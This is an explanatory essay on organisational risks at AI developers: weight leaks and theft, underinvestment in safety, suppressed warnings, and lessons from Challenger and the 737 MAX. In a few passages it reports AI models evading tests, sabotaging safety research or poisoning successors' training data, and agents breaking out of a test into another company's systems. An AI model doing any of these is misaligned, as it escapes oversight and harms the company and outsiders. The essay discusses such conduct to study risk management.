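# Organisational risks at AI developers: leaks, theft, underinvestment in safety and suppressed internal concerns

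## What an organisational risk is and how an AI developer could cause a catastrophe

In writing on AI safety, an organisational risk is the chance that a company building advanced AI unintentionally causes serious harm through its own structure, habits or incentives. The idea comes from older industries such as nuclear power and spaceflight, where investigators traced major accidents partly to schedules, reporting lines and shortcuts that staff had come to tolerate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies this idea to AI. The danger from worrying behaviour in an AI system depends largely on the company's processes for noticing and responding to it, and audits of those processes are still uncommon.

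The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. California's 2025 statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The statute sets the minimum for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control. Much of the literature covers far larger harms, up to human extinction.

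### From training to release

Training adjusts a model's weights, the huge set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has a copy and the computers to run it can use the model or alter it, for instance by training away its refusals to help with weapons.

Before that file becomes a product, developers refine the model for particular tasks and let it use more computing power on each answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage, called post-training, as a growing source of improvement. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards. Executives then decide whether to release it and in what form. Hosted access keeps the weights on the company's machines, where customers send requests to them, while an open-weight release lets anyone download the file.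 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also lists gradual release and gated access, and notes that different levels of risk may call for different choices.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the world's most advanced systems to be used this way first, because AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour, and a company that can automate their work pulls further ahead of its rivals. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to definitions that cover only models kept inside the company. A publicly sold model may also write the company's training code or generate data for its successor, so they count any model that does such privileged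 work. Their objection is strong, because selling a model to outsiders does not reduce the damage it can do inside the company.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a powerful model can endanger outsiders while it is still on the developer's servers. A thief may take the weights, an employee may misuse the model in secret, or the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it, possibly during training itself. METR contrasts this with crash tests, which make sense just before sale because a car's main danger is to the people who buy it. METR adds that a company can end the risk from a model's use by shutting down a public service or stopping its staff from using the model. Somebody can still steal the weights, however, even if no one is running the model.

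### Four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, is the usual starting point for the subject. It divides the dangers into four categories by cause. Malicious use is intentional harm by people using AI, such as terrorists designing a pathogen. An AI race has an environmental cause, because rivalry between companies or states pushes them to deploy unsafe systems although none of them wants the result. Rogue AIs, whose cause is internal to the technology, are systems that pursue goals against human interests and that their makers cannot steer. Organisational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations developing them.

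Hendrycks and colleagues class several problems as organisational risks: accidents such as a critical bug, the accidental leak of a model, its theft, a failure to invest in safety research, a failure to understand how to improve safety faster than general capability, and the suppression of staff concerns. They attribute all of these to a weak safety culture, in which staff treat safety as a constraint on their work or keep quiet about problems for fear of the consequences.

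Theft is the least clear example of an organisational risk, because a thief acts on purpose. It counts as one only insofar as the developer lacked protections it could have had. Whatever the thief does with the model afterwards is malicious use.

Other writers classify AI risks differently. Bengio and colleagues divide them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and cover developers' practices in a separate chapter on risk management. That works well as a catalogue of harms but is less useful for working out what a company should have done differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) limits its category of accidents to harm that occurs despite good intentions and reasonable safety practices. By that definition, a disaster at a company that under-resourced its safety team would not be an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues' category is wider and includes such under-resourcing.

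### How an ordinary failure becomes a large one

A leak might start with an engineer who saves a model's weights to the wrong folder, or with a setting that leaves a storage server open to the internet. Once someone has downloaded the file, they can easily copy it, and the developer cannot recall or fix the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) deals with models whose makers publish the weights on purpose, but the same problems arise after a leak. Once the weights are public, nobody can revise the choices made in training, and the versions become hard to trace as they spread. The framework also cites evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow. The leak of a larger model therefore gives away more dangerous ability than its public behaviour suggests. The leak leads to catastrophe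 if one of the many new holders removes the safeguards and uses the model to attack, say, a country's hospital networks.

An outsider may obtain a copy of a model through something as ordinary as a stolen password or a bribed employee. The thief chose this particular model, presumably has a use for it, and has good reason to keep quiet, so the company may go on believing that it holds the only copy. As METR points out, testing before release does little to prevent such theft. A model that its developer has judged too dangerous to release is still worth stealing, perhaps more so.

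The damage from too little safety work is slower and harder to see. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, rather than more capable, for example by developing methods to detect dangerous behaviour hidden inside a model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a small real case of the kind of fault this research has to catch. While tidying code, researchers at OpenAI flipped the sign of the reward in a training run, and a system meant to learn helpful, uplifting replies spent the night learning to produce hateful and sexually explicit ones. That fault was obvious to anyone who read the output, but a dangerous one may be much less visible. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected in testing. If the company has too few people looking for such faults, it ends up using the faulty model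 on its own systems. A misaligned model (one with goals its makers did not intend) could then skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code, or poison the training data of the next model, according to Charnock and colleagues. The company might then release that next model to millions of customers with the fault inside it.

Hendrycks and colleagues tell a fictional story in which warnings fail to change a company's decisions. The chief risk officer points out that the company's last model was worryingly good at hacking, but the other executives outvote the officer. A hacker then uses the new model to get unusually far into a bank's network. The officer asks to delay the next, larger model, and the chief executive replies that things turned out fine last time. The officer resigns and stays silent because of a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company. Terrorists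 later use the larger model to steal nuclear and biological secrets from governments.

A safety finding can fail to change a launch even when staff document it properly and nobody suppresses it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives.

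A suppressed warning or a small safety research budget does harm only indirectly, by removing a chance to stop something else. Suppose a developer trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Its safety team has four people and six weeks, and tests the model only with its refusals in place. One of the four suspects that the model would be far more dangerous without the refusals and asks for another month, but the manager who receives her note has promised a launch date and doesn't pass it on. By then, three hundred engineers are using the model to write internal tools. One unreviewed tool makes the weights readable from a contractor's account, and a criminal group buys the contractor's password. A month later the group is using the model to shut down water utilities, while the company still thinks the model hasn't left its control. Better access controls or a code review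 might have prevented the theft. Another month of testing, or a more senior reader for the note, might have led the company to restrict access to the model sooner.

### Hard cases

Suppose a company lawfully publishes the weights of a model, and two years later somebody finds a cheap modification that turns it into an aid for making pathogens. The company meant to publish the weights, so this is not a leak. Whether it is an organisational failure depends on how the company made the decision. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends asking before release what a model could do without its safeguards. If staff asked this and competent tests found nothing, a better organisation might well have published the model too. If nobody asked, or the answer never reached the people deciding, the failure is organisational even though the release was lawful.

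Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a similar case under malicious use, in which a well-meaning research team releases a model with biological abilities. When many groups could release such a model and one release is enough to make it public, the least cautious group decides for everyone, so part of the cause lies outside any single organisation.

A reckless decision taken knowingly is harder to classify. Suppose executives read a warning, put the chance of disaster at one in a hundred, and launch anyway. Sociologists call such a person an amoral calculator. Barkett and colleagues contrast this with the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a safety rule because no disaster has yet followed, and sincerely believe that the launch is safe. Hendrycks and colleagues call organisational causes "accidental", which fits the normalisation of deviance better than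 a knowing gamble. But the executives accepted a risk of harm without wanting the harm, and the structure that lets a few people risk other people's lives is part of the organisation. It therefore seems better to count such decisions as organisational risks. Hendrycks and colleagues appear to lean the same way, since their discussion of safety culture includes the Manhattan Project scientists who were still debating, on the day of the first nuclear test, whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

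A company might cut its testing from three months to three weeks because a rival is about to launch, and any sensible board might do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues classify such behaviour under the AI race. They also include the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that Boeing hurried to market to compete with Airbus and whose two crashes killed 346 people. Barkett and colleagues treat the same aircraft as an organisational failure. They acknowledge the pressure from Airbus but focus on how a piece of flight-control software was given more authority in steps, each of which was assessed as acceptable, while Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf. The two accounts are compatible because the categories classify causes, and one disaster can have causes both in the market and inside the firm.

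### Is it only competition?

Given that overlap, one could object that "organisational risk" may be competitive pressure under another name. If caution puts companies at a commercial disadvantage, a company that reforms itself loses ground to one that does not, so the remedy has to bind all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves provide much of the support for this objection. They expect even careful developers to be drawn into AI races, and they call a failure to stop those races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

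They answer that disasters happen where competition is weak, citing the Chernobyl reactor, the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when the space race had largely faded. Two of these examples are weaker than they look. Barkett and colleagues find that Challenger was under heavy pressure from a launch schedule that had slipped several times, and a Soviet military laboratory during the Cold War was hardly free of rivalry. The cases do show that the pressure need not come from a market, and that poor maintenance can kill people under any economic system.

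Firms under similar competitive pressure behave differently, so competition alone does not explain how they handle safety. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on evidence up to June 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 on the four-point scale, a C+, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The comparison with DeepSeek and Mistral is loose because they work in other countries under other rules. But xAI is an American company in the same race as the top three, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

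The index also contains the best evidence for the objection. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One would expect this if market pressure determined their decisions.

The grades also don't measure accidents. They are based on practices and documents, and documents can make a company look safer than it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written safety rules of twelve developers. It gave xAI 50% for risk culture, partly because xAI stated that it takes safety seriously, while eight of the twelve got 10% or less. The evidence does support the claim that companies have some freedom in how they respond to competition and that they use it differently. Nobody has yet shown how much that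 freedom lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

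## Why organisations that try to be careful still have accidents

Since the 1980s, sociologists have argued over whether good organisation can keep a hazardous technology safe or whether some accidents will happen however well people run it.

### Normal accidents

The pessimistic answer came from an accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of one of the reactors. The instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. The operators had trained for the faults they expected, but not for this combination. They concluded that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

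The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this case in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that a system is prone to such accidents when it combines interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of the system affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly, or with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. A university is complex, but people there have weeks to sort out an unexpected problem. In a reactor, two or three small faults can combine in an unforeseen way and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, however rare they are.

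Perrow also doubted that more safeguards would help, because a backup is one more part that can interact with the rest, and people who know they have a backup take more risks. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with him about backups, but think that he and his critics both wrongly assumed that accidents happen only when something breaks. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. When it unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced a false signal, as such movements normally do. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. The probe crashed even though the legs, software and engines all worked as specified, so engineers could have tested each of them separately without finding the fault.

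### The reply from the aircraft carriers

Research on high reliability organisations, which do dangerous work for long periods with very few accidents, offered a more hopeful answer. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, as Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Very young crews launch and land aircraft on a short, moving deck, among live bombs and running engines, and almost the entire crew changes every forty months. The researchers credited the Navy's record partly to constant training, in which nearly everybody teaches one job while learning another. They also found that, despite the ship's steep formal hierarchy, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to halt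 flight operations when they see a danger. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not punish anyone for a false alarm. But when the Navy shortened one ship's training period by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks to people and equipment visibly rose.

Leveson and colleagues doubt that most organisations can copy this. Halting a landing on a carrier can only make the ship safer, so a sailor can do it without knowing what is happening elsewhere. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The Berkeley group also watched carriers in peacetime, when officers lose little by cancelling flights in bad weather. In wartime, or in a company with a product to sell, safety competes with other goals. Air traffic control, another of the Berkeley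 cases, owes much of its safety record to its design. Its designers made the system loosely coupled, in Perrow's terms, by dividing the sky into sectors with few points of contact and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time.

An AI developer could borrow the sailor's rule, since pausing a training run or delaying a launch usually makes the company safer, but commercial pressure discourages it. Other Berkeley findings transfer less well, because the organisations studied understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly. Rochlin and colleagues do describe sailors relearning their jobs at sea when jets replaced propeller aircraft, but the Navy made that change over years, while AI developers release new models every few months.

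### What would settle the argument

Much of the usual evidence fits both theories. Leveson and colleagues remark that a plane crash seems to support Perrow, while the long decline in crashes seems to support the Berkeley group. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected near misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons, which readers can take as evidence of either luck or robust defences. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (Silvast and Kelman, 2013) concludes that it does not appear to be. A system may still have an accident no matter how long it has run without one, and an analyst can draw the system's boundary so that a given event does or does not count as a normal accident.

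Perrow admitted that he may have judged some systems to be complex and tightly coupled partly because he knew how often they had accidents. Even so, his ratings fit the accident record badly. He rated nuclear weapons and aircraft high on both properties, yet no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident and airliners rarely crash, while mining, lower on his chart, has historically been very dangerous. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and then looked at what they did, which cannot show that their practices caused those records.

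A fair test would judge from each plant's engineering how complex and tightly coupled it was, before anyone looked at its accidents. It would then compare complex, tightly coupled plants with similar hazards. The optimists would have a strong case if the plants that followed the Berkeley practices had far fewer accidents than the rest, and Perrow would have one if unforeseen interactions caused accidents at much the same rate in well-run and badly run plants.

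Few studies have tested normal accident theory. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted that very few tests existed seventeen years after Perrow's book. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 American oil refineries between 1993 and 1997 and found a statistically significant link between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases of hazardous substances. He suggests that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. Managers can loosen coupling that comes from their own decisions, such as an AI company's launch date, so his suggestion also gives some support to those who think careful organisations can prevent accidents.

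### How NASA came to accept a failing seal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) summarises her archival research on the accident, in which she found that people had mostly followed the rules. The press had reported that managers knew the launch was risky and broke safety rules to keep to the schedule.

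Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected the rings to come back undamaged. In 1981 a flight returned with a damaged ring. The engineers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and thought they had fixed the cause, and the next flight came back clean. When damage appeared again, further tests indicated that the backup would hold if the primary ring failed, so the joint officially remained an "acceptable risk". Each decision became the starting point for the next, and over several years the engineers accepted more and more damage. Vaughan stresses that the shuttle was unprecedented, so everybody expected anomalies in every part of it and a damaged ring did not stand out.

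NASA's reviews were supposed to catch this kind of error. Before each launch, the engineering analysis went up through four levels of review, and people with different expertise challenged it at each one. About 150 people took part in the review at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. But staff fixed each problem before the analysis moved up, so it reached the next level with more supporting data. The reviews rarely delayed a launch over a technical problem.

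On the eve of the Challenger launch, forecasters predicted colder weather than at any previous launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for at least 53°F (about 12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, which had suffered the most O-ring damage. They had prepared their charts in a hurry, and some of the data contradicted the limit they proposed. NASA managers at Marshall criticised the analysis, partly because such a limit would have delayed many later launches too. Thiokol's staff left the conference call to talk privately, and four managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone had more to say, and nobody spoke. The 34 participants were at three sites and could not see people at the other two. Staff elsewhere did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that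 people at the other sites agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch.

Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. Barkett and colleagues add that the launch schedule gradually reversed the burden of proof. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was unsafe.

NASA made many changes after Challenger, but in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia in much the same way. Insulating foam had struck the wings on earlier flights and done little harm, so engineers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. When a large piece hit Columbia's wing during launch, a manager turned down requests for satellite photographs of the damage. Official investigators concluded that NASA had not fixed the causes of the Challenger disaster.

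Three Mile Island also involved what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which the division of work keeps information from those who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Barkett and colleagues describe how the plant's operators had dealt with small anomalies informally for years, because they could not treat every one as a crisis. Their practices drifted from the written procedures, and what they knew about the plant never reached the people with the authority to act on it.

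Outside oversight of Boeing weakened. The software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could set it off. A congressional investigation found that managers at the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, had overruled the agency's own engineers when they questioned the certification. Barkett and colleagues blame decades of mostly successful collaboration, during which the regulator came to trust Boeing instead of checking its work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing told regulators the system's good record in a military tanker was evidence enough, although the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots were not told about.

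To find out what a safer organisation does differently, Vaughan compared NASA with American air traffic control, which was also short of money and staff. In 2004 the aviation authorities moved controllers from Manchester, New Hampshire, into a large new radar centre with their Boston colleagues. The controllers could no longer hear one another properly, they resented differences in pay and status, and the first two from Manchester to train on Boston's busier airspace failed. But controllers had won a legal right in the 1990s to help design new technology. A group of controllers, managers and union representatives rebuilt the control room and divided the airspace differently, and the centre became a model for others. The case suggests that it helps when the people doing the work have the standing to change it, but the comparison cannot prove this because the shuttle was an experimental technology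 and airliners are a standard one.

### When safeguards fail together

In the best-known picture of layered safeguards, by the British psychologist James Reason, each safeguard is like a slice of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, and an accident gets through only when the holes line up. If four safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all four will fail together only once in ten thousand times. On Challenger the failures were not independent. The failure of the primary ring led to the failure of the backup, and, as Leveson and colleagues point out, confidence in the backup had helped persuade people to launch.

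Take a developer with four safeguards before a launch: its own tests for dangerous abilities, an outside test, a security review and an executive's approval. The numbers that follow are illustrative. On an ordinary launch each safeguard independently misses a serious fault 10% of the time. On 5% of launches there is a hard deadline, the testers skip cases and the reviewers skim, and each safeguard misses the fault 60% of the time. The chance that all four miss it is

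0.95 × 0.10⁴ + 0.05 × 0.60⁴ ≈ 0.0066,

or about 0.66%. Averaged over all launches, each safeguard fails 12.5% of the time. Four independent safeguards with that failure rate would all fail only about 0.024% of the time (0.125⁴). The shared deadline therefore makes a complete failure about 27 times as likely, and an auditor who examined the safeguards one at a time would see no difference.

Almost 99% of the complete failures in this example happen on the rushed 5% of launches. Adding a fifth safeguard of the same kind lowers the overall rate of complete failure only from 0.66% to 0.39%. Protecting one of the existing four from deadline pressure, so that it fails 10% of the time even on rushed launches, lowers the rate to about 0.12%. This supports Barkett and colleagues' recommendation that safety staff should report to someone outside the chain of managers responsible for shipping the product,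 and should have the power to stop a launch.

Kroll and colleagues regard the Swiss cheese model as outdated because it treats failures as random. That is a fair criticism of simply multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities together, but James Reason, who proposed the model, allowed for hidden conditions, such as understaffing or time pressure, that open holes in several safeguards at once.

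### Safety culture and the trouble with measuring it

Safety culture means the shared habits that lead an organisation's members to treat safety as a goal and report problems without fear. Outsiders can judge it by behaviour, since they cannot observe attitudes. They can find out whether staff report near misses and how managers respond, whether anyone below senior management has ever stopped a launch, and whether investigations of small faults lead to repairs or to blame. They can also ask whether managers require evidence that a product is safe before launching it, or require evidence that it is dangerous before stopping the launch.

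Another sign of how careful a company is is whether it decides in advance which findings will delay a launch. Kroll and colleagues give an example from the software industry called site reliability engineering. Managers of a large internet service agree beforehand on how much failure they will tolerate, known as the error budget. Once engineers have used it up, they hold back new features. Senior managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately awkward and requires a written review afterwards. The arrangement works partly because outages cost the company money. Where the harm would fall on outsiders, Kroll and colleagues expect that regulation or other outside pressure will have to hold companies to such limits.

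Companies in older industries measure safety culture with staff questionnaires, audits, and counts of injuries and near misses. All of these can mislead. The standard warning about injury counts is BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. In *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*, Bill Hoyle, a retired investigations manager at the US Chemical Safety Board who was by then advising a trade union, told Safety+Health that the refinery had a very low injury rate while its safety culture was "in shambles". The low rate of slips and cuts had little to do with the risk of a processing unit exploding. A rising count of near misses may mean more danger or more honest reporting. Employees who are afraid to report a fault may be just as afraid to answer a questionnaire honestly.

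Research offers limited help. Kroll and colleagues note that research on teams where people feel safe to speak up has measured productivity and profit more often than safety. They also warn against treating culture as something managers can install. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate has had little effect when the rest of the group knew the dissenter was only playing a role.

### Applying accident theory to AI developers

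The overnight training run at OpenAI with the reversed reward was a small accident of the kind Perrow described. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that the same bug also reversed a term in the training objective that concerns how far the model's text strays from ordinary language. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but with both reversed the output stayed fluent. The researchers had told their human raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the reversed reward favoured it. The researchers were asleep during the run, and afterwards suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, just as any worker on Toyota's assembly lines can pull a cord to stop production. This is close to the sailors' rule on the carriers. Nobody came to harm, and one bug is little evidence of how often such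 things happen, but in this case an ordinary slip and a reasonable instruction combined to produce a result that nobody had foreseen.

Barkett and colleagues apply the theory to whole companies. They take the mechanisms they find in Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and look for each of them at AI developers. They argue that people who want to delay a release now have to win the argument against those who want speed, and that each model released without a disaster makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next, more capable one. Developers also write, run and enforce the tests meant to restrain them, much as Boeing's employees certified their own aircraft. Barkett and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems, as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

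Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the full evidence for this kind of drift becomes available only after a disaster. The resignations of safety researchers and the rewriting of safety policies fit the theory, but they also fit companies learning under difficult conditions. To tell these apart, they propose dating each revision of a company's safety rules and checking whether it follows new findings about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest drift. The weakened promises to pause, some of which now depend on what rivals do, look more like drift. But a handful of promises is weak evidence, and the systematic comparison is left to future research.

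*Unsafe at any AUC*, whose title refers to a common score for a model's accuracy, sorts examples from a wider range of disasters under six recurring faults, such as constant rush and hostility to bad news. At Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, the risk department ran a test which indicated that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. Rates rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years after the change. The main lesson Kroll and colleagues draw for AI, from the Mars Polar Lander, is that a good test score doesn't show that a model is safe in use, because safety also depends on its users, its operators and the company's incentives.

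Their cases illustrate the six faults well but cannot establish how dangerous those faults are. Chernobyl alone is an example of three of them, and the paper has no comparison group of companies that rushed and ignored bad news but never had a disaster. The two papers also use the same theory for different purposes. Barkett and colleagues worry about a failure too large to recover from, while Kroll and colleagues reject speculation about apocalyptic future systems and want to focus on the harm AI does now. Accident theory cannot settle this disagreement because it describes how organisations miss dangers, not how large the dangers are.

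### How far the analogy holds

The most serious weakness of the comparison is that the historical cases are all failures. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which rarely happens to an organisation that is still intact. Several years of memos from any busy engineering company would probably contain anomalies that people learned to tolerate. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, including oil, nuclear power, health care and railways. If the process is that common, AI developers are probably subject to it too. But most organisations that tolerate anomalies never have a catastrophe, so finding the process at a developer is only weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely there.

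AI also lacks settled engineering standards, which makes it hard to say what counts as deviance. Two competent researchers may disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign or a harmless quirk. The difference from NASA is smaller than it looks, because the shuttle engineers wrote their standards while the shuttle was already flying. The closest thing AI developers have to a standard is the safety rules each company publishes. Outsiders can check a company against its rules, although the company can rewrite them.

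AI developers also have few past accidents from which to estimate a failure rate or learn which remedies work. Airlines, by contrast, developed their checklists largely in response to crashes, and investigators could work out afterwards what had gone wrong. AI developers do have more warning than NASA or Boeing had. They employ safety researchers and discuss these risks in public far more, as Barkett and colleagues concede. But such awareness isn't reliable protection, since NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 even though everyone there had heard of Challenger.

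The best reason for optimism is that developers can change software quickly. NASA could not repair a booster in flight, but a developer can withdraw or correct a model on its own servers within hours, which in Perrow's terms loosens the coupling. It cannot do this for copies of the model that it no longer controls. Fast change also removes the stability that helped the Berkeley organisations, and sometimes the update itself causes the accident. In 2024 a badly formatted update to a popular security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and finance.

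## Leaks: when weights or internal material get out by mistake

A leak occurs when model weights, code or internal information get out by mistake or when an insider discloses them without authorisation. Theft by an outsider is not a leak. Insiders include the developer's staff and any customers or researchers to whom it has given a copy. There are four kinds of leak, which differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

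Only a leak of weights can lead directly to a catastrophe, because whoever downloads the file has a working model. Source code and notes on training methods mostly help rivals, who would still need data, chips and months of training to produce a model. They can add to the danger indirectly by helping a less careful company catch up or by showing attackers how the safeguards work. Leaked documents usually just give competitors and the public information early, though a few would be hazardous, such as a test report that reproduces a model's instructions for making a pathogen. A worker who takes a safety concern to a journalist or an outside expert may even make a catastrophe less likely, since outsiders might not otherwise learn of the problem. Companies often call this a leak too, and have dismissed staff over alleged leaks.

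### Two models that got out

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA family of language models to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. They had to request access and accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later somebody posted the whole package on the anonymous message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another's computers. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, other users promptly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, sites for sharing code and models, and Meta filed takedown requests. Vice called the incident the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its practice of sharing models with researchers.

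The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The LLaMA family beat GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, on all 20 test tasks. Users on 4chan claimed to be running LLaMA on their own computers. No serious harm from the leaked copies is publicly known, though private use leaves few traces. In July 2023 Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

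The second leak began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. The model used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company, and people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on less powerful computers. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2.

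Mensch apparently did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. VentureBeat reports that he commented under them, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". By then someone had made an unquantised version. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in most early tests the model did at least as well as Mixtral, the best model Mistral had openly released. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace it but did not stop it spreading. Any harm from the leak seems to have been commercial.

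Mistral and Meta had both given their models to outsiders before the models leaked. Each additional holder makes a leak more likely. If each of 100 holders independently had a 1% chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. Hosted access lets outsiders use a model without holding a copy. Neither leak led to known harm, but that is little reassurance about today's models, which are far more capable. Neither company had treated its model as dangerous, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the leaked one "quite openly".

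### Exposed code and documents

The confirmed exposures of 2025 and 2026 mostly involved code and documents, and several happened at Anthropic. In March 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files from the company's website system were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The system made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. Many were unused logos and banners, but the files also included details of a retreat for chief executives and a draft announcement of an unreleased model called Mythos. The draft described unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic secured the files after Fortune alerted it. The company blamed human error and said the material did not involve its AI systems, customer data or security architecture.

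Days later Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Companies usually scramble such code before they ship it. According to *Inside Claude Code*, another article in The Batch, the 30 March release included a source map, a file that can be used to turn the scrambled code back into the original. Somebody did this and posted more than 512,000 lines of the original code. Anthropic promptly withdrew the package, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times. The security company Trend Micro explains that the packaging tool generated source maps by default, so somebody had to remember to exclude them. Anthropic had already exposed an early version of Claude Code's source in February 2025.

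The leak exposed the harness, the software around a model that lets it use other tools and holds some of its guardrails, but no weights. A rival could use the code to improve its own product. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the security researcher Roy Paz also worried that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help skilled attackers get around its safeguards.

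Paz thought that somebody had bypassed the normal release checks, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, its normal checks failed to prevent the release of half a million lines of confidential code. In both of the March accidents, material became public unless an employee remembered to prevent it. If the files had been private by default, the same lapse would have been harmless. Apple made a similar mistake in late 2025, when it exposed the code of its App Store website, so the problem is not limited to AI companies. The Anthropic cases are weak evidence about how well the company protects its weights, which are a different kind of file in a different system. They show that a company with a strong reputation for safety still makes ordinary publishing errors, and can repeat one within about a year.

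Software can also expose data when no employee makes a mistake at the time of release. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had sent training and evaluation data, including 53 images from ChatGPT users, to outside services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error*.

### Why nobody can take a leaked model back

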